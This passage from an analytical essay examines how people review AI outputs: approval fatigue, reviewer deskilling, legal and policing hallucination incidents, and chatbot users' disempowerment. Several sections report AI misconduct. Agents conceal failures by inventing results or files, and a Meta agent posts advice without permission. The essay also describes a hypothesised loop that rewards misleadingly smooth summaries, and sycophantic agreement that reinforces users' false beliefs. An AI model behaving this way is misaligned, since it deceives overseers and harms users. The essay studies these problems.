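The typical reviewer kept up by roughly doubling the number of pull requests approved without comment, while still commenting on about three a month. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or no reading at all. If every comment reflects a real check, a human checked between 21% and 68% of pull requests in April 2026.

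Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests as before, and the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. A reviewer who tried to read everything in the same number of hours would have had less than 30% as much time per line as before.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. These records don't support the suspicion that reviewers approve AI-written code without scrutiny. Across the company, however, human review became less common as the volume of pull requests rose.

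Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) with no trace of AI received a formal review by another person. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, whose work shows stronger signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

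*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Pull requests from developers with little history in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Newcomers are the most likely to miss how a change affects the rest of a program, so their work should get more scrutiny. However, the newcomers may have been working on easier tasks, a question *On Autopilot?* leaves to later research.

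Reviewers can use AI themselves. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers who responded had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. But the results did not support the idea that reviewing with AI removes the problem of volume, and interviews suggested that developers may use it because they already have too much to review. In the same survey, 89% said they check whether AI-written review comments are valid, though the doubts raised earlier about self-reports apply here too.

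### What the reviewer can't see

A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the information needed to spot an error. If the chatbot had searched the web and copied the limit from a neighbouring area's table, the refusal letter would show only a dollar figure, and the officer could not learn its source by rereading the letter.

AI agents do more of their work out of sight. Mitchell and colleagues list what someone overseeing an agent would have to follow: its written reasoning, the tools it uses and their settings, its changes of plan, its exchanges with other software, and its outputs. This material appears quickly and in several places, and some of it can change or disappear. The user may be unable to find out even something as simple as why the agent used one tool and not another.

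Small details can decide whether an action is safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending code to an online repository, which can be routine if the repository is private but can leak company secrets if it is public. A user who sees the command but doesn't know whether the repository is public cannot tell if it is safe by reading the command more carefully.

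People rely on shortcuts when they can't follow everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and are often right, but a plan doesn't reveal mistakes in carrying it out, and a test covers only the faults somebody thought to test for.

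Reading an agent's own report is a poor substitute for inspecting its work. Agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. A manager who counts reading the report as a review checks the work only against another output of the same system.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can change files and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission before each potentially risky step. A long task can involve dozens of these requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who, after approving one request after another, stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

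Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans, the outlines that the agent presents before starting a task. Users may look more closely when a request concerns the whole task and comes up less often. They may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they find.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either, because most commands are harmless. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. One user rejects 30 of the 1,000 at random, and another rejects the dangerous one and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97%, but the first user will almost always let the dangerous command through. It is a similar mistake to treat frequent disagreement with the software as a sign of meaningful review, as some of the policies Green surveyed do.

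Planting a known danger is a better way to measure whether reviewers catch errors. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

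The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. But fatigue cannot be the main reason for the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Giving users a rest every 20 requests would not prevent most of the failures.

Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product, which now replaces most permission requests with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and a developer might take more care over a real project. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The result does not show how many testers never read the command (a low *v*) and how many read it and saw nothing wrong (a low *d*). Since the testers were professionals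 and the command was clearly dangerous, many probably did not read it.

Many users turn off permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by the news site The Decoder, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That could be a sensible use of attention, but the figures don't measure whether they stepped in when it mattered.

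### Losing the skill to judge

A reviewer needs to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and people learn most kinds of work by doing them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away this practice. The machine handles routine cases, and the operator steps in only when something goes wrong. These cases are usually the hardest, and the operator has had little recent practice and may not know what the machine has been doing. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so a very reliable system can leave its operator least prepared when it fails.

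An officer who has worked out eligibility by hand for ten years may notice that a limit looks too low for the city. After several years of approving drafts, the same officer may have lost this ability, and a new colleague who has only approved drafts may never develop it. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that skilled people can also lack the knowledge a task requires, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

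Their paper argues a position using other people's research, and much of its evidence on language models is early or comes from users' own accounts. The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine and concerns an image-recognition system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors then used the AI on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

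Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was six percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

This skill is close to the one a reviewer needs, because a doctor using the AI still has to find the polyps it fails to mark. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things may also have changed. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

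Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have come to rely on the software and searched less thoroughly without it. A reminder could correct that within a week, whereas a doctor who could no longer recognise a flat, pale polyp would need retraining. The study did not follow the doctors after the AI was permanently removed, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. Its results are a reason to test reviewers regularly on unaided work, but they do not show how quickly an officer who reads chatbot letters would lose the ability to judge them.

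### When careless approvals become training signals

A missed error harms the people it affects directly, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it could also make later errors harder to catch. Developers train models on people's reactions to their outputs, and often judge agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users object. If a tired reviewer approves a bad plan, the developer may record it as a success.

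Training a model on records of reviewers' approvals would favour whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then see fewer of the details that might have alerted them to errors, and would approve more outputs without thinking. Those approvals would feed the next round of training. This could happen without any developer intending it, if developers treated every approval as meaning that someone had examined the work and found it correct.

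Whether the loop starts depends on who approves the agent's work, which I'll illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose the agent can write either a full report that mentions its doubts or a smooth summary that omits them.

| Reviewer | Approves the full report | Approves the smooth summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 60% |
| Tired | 70% | 95% |

If a fifth of reviewers are tired, reviewers as a group approve the full report 78% of the time and the smooth summary 67%, so training favours the full report. If half are tired, the approval rates are 75% and 77.5%, so training favours the summary. Smooth summaries then make reviewers less attentive, which raises the share of careless approvals. A developer could therefore see no problem for a long time and then have one develop quickly.

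The same process could also favor agents that conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid a failure by making up results or files. If reviewers seldom open the files, they will approve an agent that invents one about as often as an agent that does the work. If someone had used the testers' decisions in Anthropic's experiment to teach a model which commands are acceptable, about 86% of the dangerous commands would have been labeled "approved".

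The loop is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured it in a deployed system. It depends on developers training on approvals without checking them against other evidence. Many developers also train on automated tests and on feedback from other models, which would weaken the loop by giving careless approvals less weight. Mitchell and colleagues worry, however, that such methods make human feedback less able to correct a model's faults. Developers who train on approvals still have good reason to find out first how carefully people review.

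### Twice the code and no more reversals

If thinner review let more errors through, the software company should have had more trouble with its code. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found almost none. Their main measure was reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than pull requests, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the total. Reverts did not make up a larger share of developers' pull requests after they started using AI.

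The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code soon afterwards. Within a week of such a change, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but also more likely to submit a new feature there, by about the same margin. These authors therefore seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular.

Human reviewers commented on about half as large a share of the code as before, yet the share of changes that had to be undone did not rise suddenly in the months that followed. This is evidence against the bleakest view of thin review. Perhaps human reviewers had never caught many serious faults, so the company lost little when they read less. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults instead, or the AI may have written better code than people did. The share of reverts is compatible with all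 three explanations, though each would mean something different for the value of a human reviewer.

It is also compatible with more hidden faults. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it:

share of changes reverted = share with a fault × share of faults that someone finds and reverts

If 4% of changes have a fault and people find and revert half of the faulty ones, the revert rate is 2%. If the share with a fault rises to 6% but people find and revert only a third of those, the revert rate is still 2%. People plausibly did find a smaller share of the faults, since fewer of them were reading the code. The company's label for AI-written code may also have gone mainly to safer changes.

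Comparing developers with their own earlier output, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes grew 2.6-fold by April 2026, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. The difference would be worrying if developers were fixing new bugs in AI-written code, but they may instead have used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. The researchers had no access to the records that would show which. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower problems, such as code that becomes harder to maintain or faults that surface later.

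The company was also a favourable case. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and it had many new code repositories, where AI helped more than in old ones. Reviewing less is also relatively safe in software, because automated tests catch some errors and developers can undo many changes. The housing office's closest equivalent to undoing a change is a successful appeal, but a family that believes the wrong limit in its letter has no reason to appeal. The office could therefore send many more wrongful refusals without any rise in the share of refusals it later overturns.

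## Harms that a check would have prevented

A lawyer, a consulting firm, a police force and an engineer each relied on false or faulty output from an AI system. The incidents in this section came to light because someone spotted the error, whereas most wrongful refusals in the housing office would go unnoticed.

It is tempting to say that a quick check would have prevented the harm in every case. For that to be true, a competent person with a realistic amount of time must have been able to catch the error, and the harm must have depended on it. Let *c* be the chance that a check catches the error and stops it in time, *h₁* the chance of harm if the error stands, and *h₀* the chance of harm if somebody corrects it. Then

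reduction in the chance of harm = *c* × (*h₁* − *h₀*)

In the housing example, an officer who opened the table would almost certainly have seen the correct limit, and the office refused the family only because it used the wrong one. Both *c* and the difference *h₁* − *h₀* are therefore close to 1. If the family had also been ineligible for another reason, the office would have refused them even after checking the limit.

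### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

The defence lawyer Stephen Aarons was appealing the murder conviction of a client serving a life sentence in New Mexico. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". According to the Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report from September 2026, he filed a brief he had not verified, which contained made-up police testimony and witnesses who did not exist.

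The lawyer already had the trial transcript, which would have exposed the error. Searching it for each witness's name would have taken minutes and shown that the invented witnesses were not in it. Checking everything the brief said about real witnesses would have taken much longer, but a lawyer who writes a murder appeal has to know the trial record anyway, and a competent one would have caught the invented witnesses.

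The New Mexico Supreme Court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. He told Reuters that he had made an honest mistake and had not understood how far AI could invent facts. A public defender took over his client's appeal in September, so the client will probably wait longer for a decision. The appeal was still pending, so nobody could say whether the false brief had damaged the client's chances.

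An earlier case shows how a check can fail when it relies on the same source as the error. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, which would also have made a proper check harder. When their opponents and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

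### The database of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. His database held 206 cases by that July (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through referrals and targeted searches and uses software to extract and label the details.

He includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, though he makes exceptions for some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

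The count cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. It also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed or discussed. The 2,334 cases would imply about 4,700 filings with invented material if courts noticed and discussed half of them, and about 47,000 if they noticed and discussed one in 20. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found, but he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many, "all things considered".

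The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise, since courts take time to rule on a filing and he takes time to find the ruling. The count would also fall if errors became harder to spot. An opponent can easily show that a cited decision doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

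The harm in these cases often falls on people other than the client. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. In those cases, a check would have made little difference to the result for the client, but it would have saved opponents the hours they spent looking for decisions that did not exist.

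Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer, as Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in an analysis of the database for Stanford Law School, quoted by Willison (2025). A check that is easy for a lawyer is less realistic for someone without legal training. They can type the name of a case into a search engine, but they may not know that a chatbot can invent one, and they may struggle to tell whether a real decision supports their argument.

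The consequences for these litigants also vary. In 2023, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer who had cited two invented cases, and ordered that person to pay legal fees and costs. That year, a court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a man who had cited fictitious authorities. Charlotin records that the court also found no merit in the man's grounds of appeal, so accurate citations would probably not have changed the outcome.

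Courts sometimes consider how much time a lawyer had to check a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief that contained authorities invented by AI. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the two who had more time to check the brief. The third, the local counsel, said he had received it at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

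### False references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. The department paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) and published the final report in July 2025.

The same department released letters under freedom-of-information law that describe the errors (DEWR, 2025). The report cited two nonexistent works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one on five pages. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the complaint, it used Carney's article to justify principles of software design, although the article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025)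 wrote in *Fortune* that the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had approved AI tools for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the faulty references without saying that AI was the cause.

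Deloitte submitted the references and the department published them, both treating them as correct. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, told Newsday (2025) that he had alerted the media. The department learned of the problem from a journalist on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

A search for each title would have exposed the invented works. If each search took two minutes, checking that an illustrative 150 references exist would take five hours, which is little time for a report at this price. Checking whether Carney's article supported the point would have taken longer, because someone would have had to read it. Deloitte had procedures that should have covered this, and it accepted in its letter of apology that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025).

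The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte also corrected the report and said that the findings and recommendations were unchanged. Its chief risk officer directed the review behind that assurance, so the assurance is not independent evidence. But the department did not identify in its letters any recommendation that depended on an invented source, or any jobseeker who lost money because of one. A check would have prevented the refund and the embarrassment, but there is no sign that it would have changed the advice.

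### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group advises the city council on safety at large events, and in this case it relied mainly on West Midlands Police. In a written report to the group on 24 October, the police said that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United in November 2023, but that match never took place.

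Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated for the government and reported his findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). An interviewee from the force told his inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, adds that the force had not authorised the use of Copilot.

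The order of events matters for deciding what a check would have changed.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Police briefed the group orally | Nothing materially inaccurate, apart from a discrepancy about burned flags |
| 10 October | Police wrote to the group's chair to justify excluding the fans | Several about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam |
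| 16 October | Police gave a second oral briefing and the group decided on the ban | The briefing did not repeat the letter's false claims |
| 24 October | The group reconsidered the ban using a written police report | The claims in the letter, further ones and the invented match |

It is unclear how many of the errors came from AI. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report but links only the invented match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee, which saw further confidential evidence, says that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It also says that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search.

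Checking the match against a list of Maccabi's results would have taken a minute or two. The claims about Amsterdam would have taken longer to check, but the force already had much of the evidence. Its report said 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but its records of a briefing by Dutch commanders put the number at about 2,000. The report also said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by pro-Palestinian demonstrators. The official Dutch reports that the force had assessed said the same. The force also had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report did not go through it.

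A competent officer could therefore have caught these errors, but it is less clear that this would have prevented the ban. The invented match cannot have caused the decision of 16 October, because it first appeared in the report eight days later. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) describes that later report as having "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but it can only have helped to keep the ban in place. If members of the group had spotted the invented match on 24 October, they might have distrusted the rest of the report and changed their minds, or they might have deleted one sentence and confirmed the ban.

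The earlier claims about Amsterdam had more chance to influence the decision. A review by football policing specialists found that the force's assessment of events there had been the "tipping point" for recommending the ban, and Cooke notes that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds. But the force preferred to exclude the fans even before it wrote the letter of 10 October. It also had real intelligence that there was a danger, including calls for people in Birmingham to arm themselves. Correcting the claims would have weakened the argument for a ban but might not have prevented one.

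Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments. This makes it harder to blame the software for the outcome, because people who already expect fans to be violent may accept false claims from any source. Requiring officers to check AI outputs would not have corrected the figure for the number of Dutch police, which the former chief constable described as a "professional assumption".

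The group's questions may have made the problem worse. On 9 October, its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, and their reply contained the false claims. Before the meeting on 24 October, the chair asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and received the report with the invented match. Asking for more reasons is a sensible response to a weak case, but someone with an AI tool can produce them very quickly, so the group needed to check some of them against an outside source. The MPs criticised the group for failing to challenge the police's evidence, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

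One further harm clearly depended on the Copilot error. In December and January, the chief constable told MPs that the invented match had not come from AI, and then had to correct himself and apologise. The MPs accepted that he had not misled them intentionally, because nobody had told him otherwise, but criticised him for not looking into it after their first question. The force also damaged its relations with Birmingham's Jewish community, though much of that harm came from the ban and from failing to consult local Jewish representatives beforehand. In August 2026, the police watchdog said it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member, but had not decided whether any of them had a case to answer.

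### An AI agent's advice at Meta

In 2026, an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says a colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question and the agent then posted an answer without permission. An employee acted on the answer, and this gave engineers access to large amounts of data they were not authorised to see. The access lasted more than two hours according to ITPro, and almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company said that no user data had been mishandled and that the engineer could have avoided the problem by making other checks.

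The exposure depended directly on the advice, so *h₁* − *h₀* is large. The chance that a check would have caught the fault is harder to estimate. If the agent had recommended opening a set of files to everyone, a colleague who knew the permission system could have seen the danger in minutes. If the exposure came from an unexpected interaction between two systems, even an expert might have needed a trial run with dummy data. Meta's statement that checks would have prevented the incident is plausible, but it also draws attention to the employee and away from the company's decision to let an agent post answers where engineers look for help.

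### Why known cases look easy to prevent

Checks seem quicker after somebody has found the error. Looking up one football match takes a minute, but on 23 October nobody at the police force knew that the match was the claim to look up. They would have had to check every factual claim in the report. A fair estimate of the work is therefore the time needed to check the whole document, or a reasonable sample of it. Deloitte and Aarons could still have spared that time, given what was at stake.

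Known cases are also easier to prevent than errors in general. An incident becomes public only if someone can show that the output was wrong, so the public record mostly contains errors that a check can expose, such as references to nonexistent books and football matches. A consultant's report that slightly misstates a real judgment may mislead a department for years without anyone noticing, and a reviewer who spent an afternoon checking it might also miss the error.

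Luck also played a part in finding these errors. A researcher in the relevant area of law happened to read Deloitte's report. A newspaper got the West Midlands report through a leak and asked Dutch police about its claims. Most documents that people write with AI don't get readers like these. The four incidents show that unchecked outputs can cause harm in serious organisations, but not how often this happens.

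### Private decisions

The family that receives the officer's refusal letter might ask a chatbot whether it is worth appealing, and drop the matter if the answer is no. No colleague, judge or journalist would see that exchange. People ask chatbots many similar questions about their health, relationships and money, and usually nobody else is responsible for checking the answers.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations, held from 12 to 19 December 2025, with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This differs from overreliance because a user can be disempowered even when the model says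 nothing false. For instance, someone might send a well-written message that does not express what they feel.

A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation could disempower the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. Where it was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as users expressing regret or acting on false beliefs.

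| Type of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

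These shares are small, but the number of conversations is very large. In one week's sample, roughly 720 conversations showed signs of actual harm from reality distortion and 270 from action distortion. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, as did about 5% of those on healthcare and wellness. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks whether their partner loves them has no comparable test.

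Sharma and colleagues say that their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The figures for potential harm could also be too low, because the filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. But they could instead be too high, because if Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. In tests, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, so it may still have confused moderate with severe.

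### Treating the model as an authority

The study also measured "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance. At the moderate level, users regularly placed the AI's judgement above their own, with remarks such as "you know better than me". At the severe level, users submitted to it outright, and some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

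Most often, though, users treat the AI as an expert, mentor or adviser on careers, relationships and other life decisions. This is closer to the housing officer's attitude than the more dramatic examples. Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable, and Sharma and colleagues do not treat authority projection as harmful in itself. Their sample of 539 conversations also included some that were misclassified, among them many in which the user had made the AI play the servant.

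When users projected authority onto the AI more strongly, their conversations more often had disempowerment potential, and the conversations with that potential more often showed signs of actual harm. Of the four risk factors studied, authority projection and emotional attachment had the strongest links to actual harm. These are correlations, so they don't establish the cause. Treating the AI as an authority may lead people to act on bad answers, or people in a crisis may be more likely both to seek an authority and to make decisions they regret.

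In conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality, Claude rarely invented facts. More often it agreed too readily with what the user already believed, or gave precise answers to questions that nobody could answer with certainty. Some users asked "am I crazy?" while describing an elaborate plot against them, and treated Claude's reassurance as proof. They sensibly sought a second opinion, but from the system that had helped build the belief.

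In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, and users who are satisfied with an answer have little reason to check it.

### Whether people follow personal advice

Conversation logs seldom show what people did next. In a 2025 study, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked people directly. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes about topics such as health, careers and relationships reported following its advice. This suggests that a short conversation can affect decisions outside the chat. But people can follow advice without benefiting from it, and somebody who changes jobs on a chatbot's recommendation seldom learns how the old job would have turned out.

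Following advice doesn't prove blind trust either. A person may follow a suggestion to see a doctor because it is obviously sensible, or because a friend agreed. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment on moral advice in which people seldom adopted recommendations that came with bad justifications, so they were evidently judging the reasons to some extent. This protects people much less when bad advice comes with persuasive reasons. The paper also describes research that found models' personal advice more sycophantic than advice from people, so the reasons may be persuasive partly because they flatter the user.

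### What a check could do in private life

"Prevented" is harder to define for a private decision. A user who asks a chatbot about a medicine's dose can check the leaflet in the box. The family deciding whether to appeal can ring a housing charity or look up the income limit. These checks take little effort, and a competent person making them would probably catch a factual error.

A user can't look up in a leaflet whether to end a relationship. In some of the cases of actual harm that Sharma and colleagues describe, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". The useful check would have been to wait until the next morning before sending the message, or to ask themselves whether it sounded like them. This takes almost no effort, and people who regretted the message immediately might well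 have felt the same on a second reading. But some of those relationships were already in trouble and could have ended after a message in the user's own words, so *h₀* is well above zero.

Waiting would be less help to the users who came to believe in conspiracies. Some ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, and most said they still believed, rather than expressing regret. Rereading the conversation would have shown them only more agreement. They needed someone outside the conversation to disagree with them, but some had few people left to ask.

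## When acting without a check is reasonable

Acting on a model's answer without checking it can be reasonable, depending on how often the model errs, how much harm its errors would do, and how good the check would be. Checking takes time, and sometimes the person checking is the one who is wrong. Nobody checks everything they are told. Patients take prescribed tablets without reading the clinical trials, and translators who find a word in one dictionary rarely consult a second.

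### The case for deference

Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational". They think deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy in areas such as risk assessment. If a chatbot gets income limits right more often than the housing officer does from memory, the officer will make fewer mistakes by always following it. Checking 40 letters at ten minutes each would also take nearly seven hours, and other families would wait longer for their decisions.

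Whether acting without a check is reasonable also depends on what people would do without the AI. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in a county clerk's office researching their options. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

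Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, make a similar argument about medicine. They tested models on cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Following a model's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Doing nothing is a weak baseline, though, because a doctor without AI would usually do something.

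The comparison with doctors and dictionaries is weaker when nobody else has checked the model's output. A patient who doesn't verify a prescription is still protected by the doctor's exams, the pharmacist's review and the regulator's approval of the drug. But an officer may be the first person to look at a chatbot's answer about one area's income limit. The comparison therefore supports deference mainly where somebody has measured how well the model does the specific task, as researchers have often done in medicine.

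### Doctors who scored below the model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that people can waste good advice. In this trial, mentioned earlier, GPT-4 alone did better than doctors who had access to it. Doctors had an hour for up to six cases, and graders marked their diagnoses, their reasons for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

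The size of GPT-4's lead is uncertain. It worked through the six cases only three times. Its estimated advantage over doctors working without it was 16 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30. The researchers had also refined its prompt, while 14 of the 50 doctors had used a language model once or never. The trial took place in late 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Doctors gained more from AI in later trials. In a second trial by Goh's group, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

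*From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two assessments. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered exam questions, saw the answer and sources from a system called CORA, and could then change their own answers.

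| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure in the table follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the gap between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

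In an April 2026 trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors using a much newer model, GPT-5.4, wrote better treatment plans than they did with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from the model. If they had added all of its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their own plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This result supports using more of the model's advice, but also keeping the doctor, who contributed things the model had missed.

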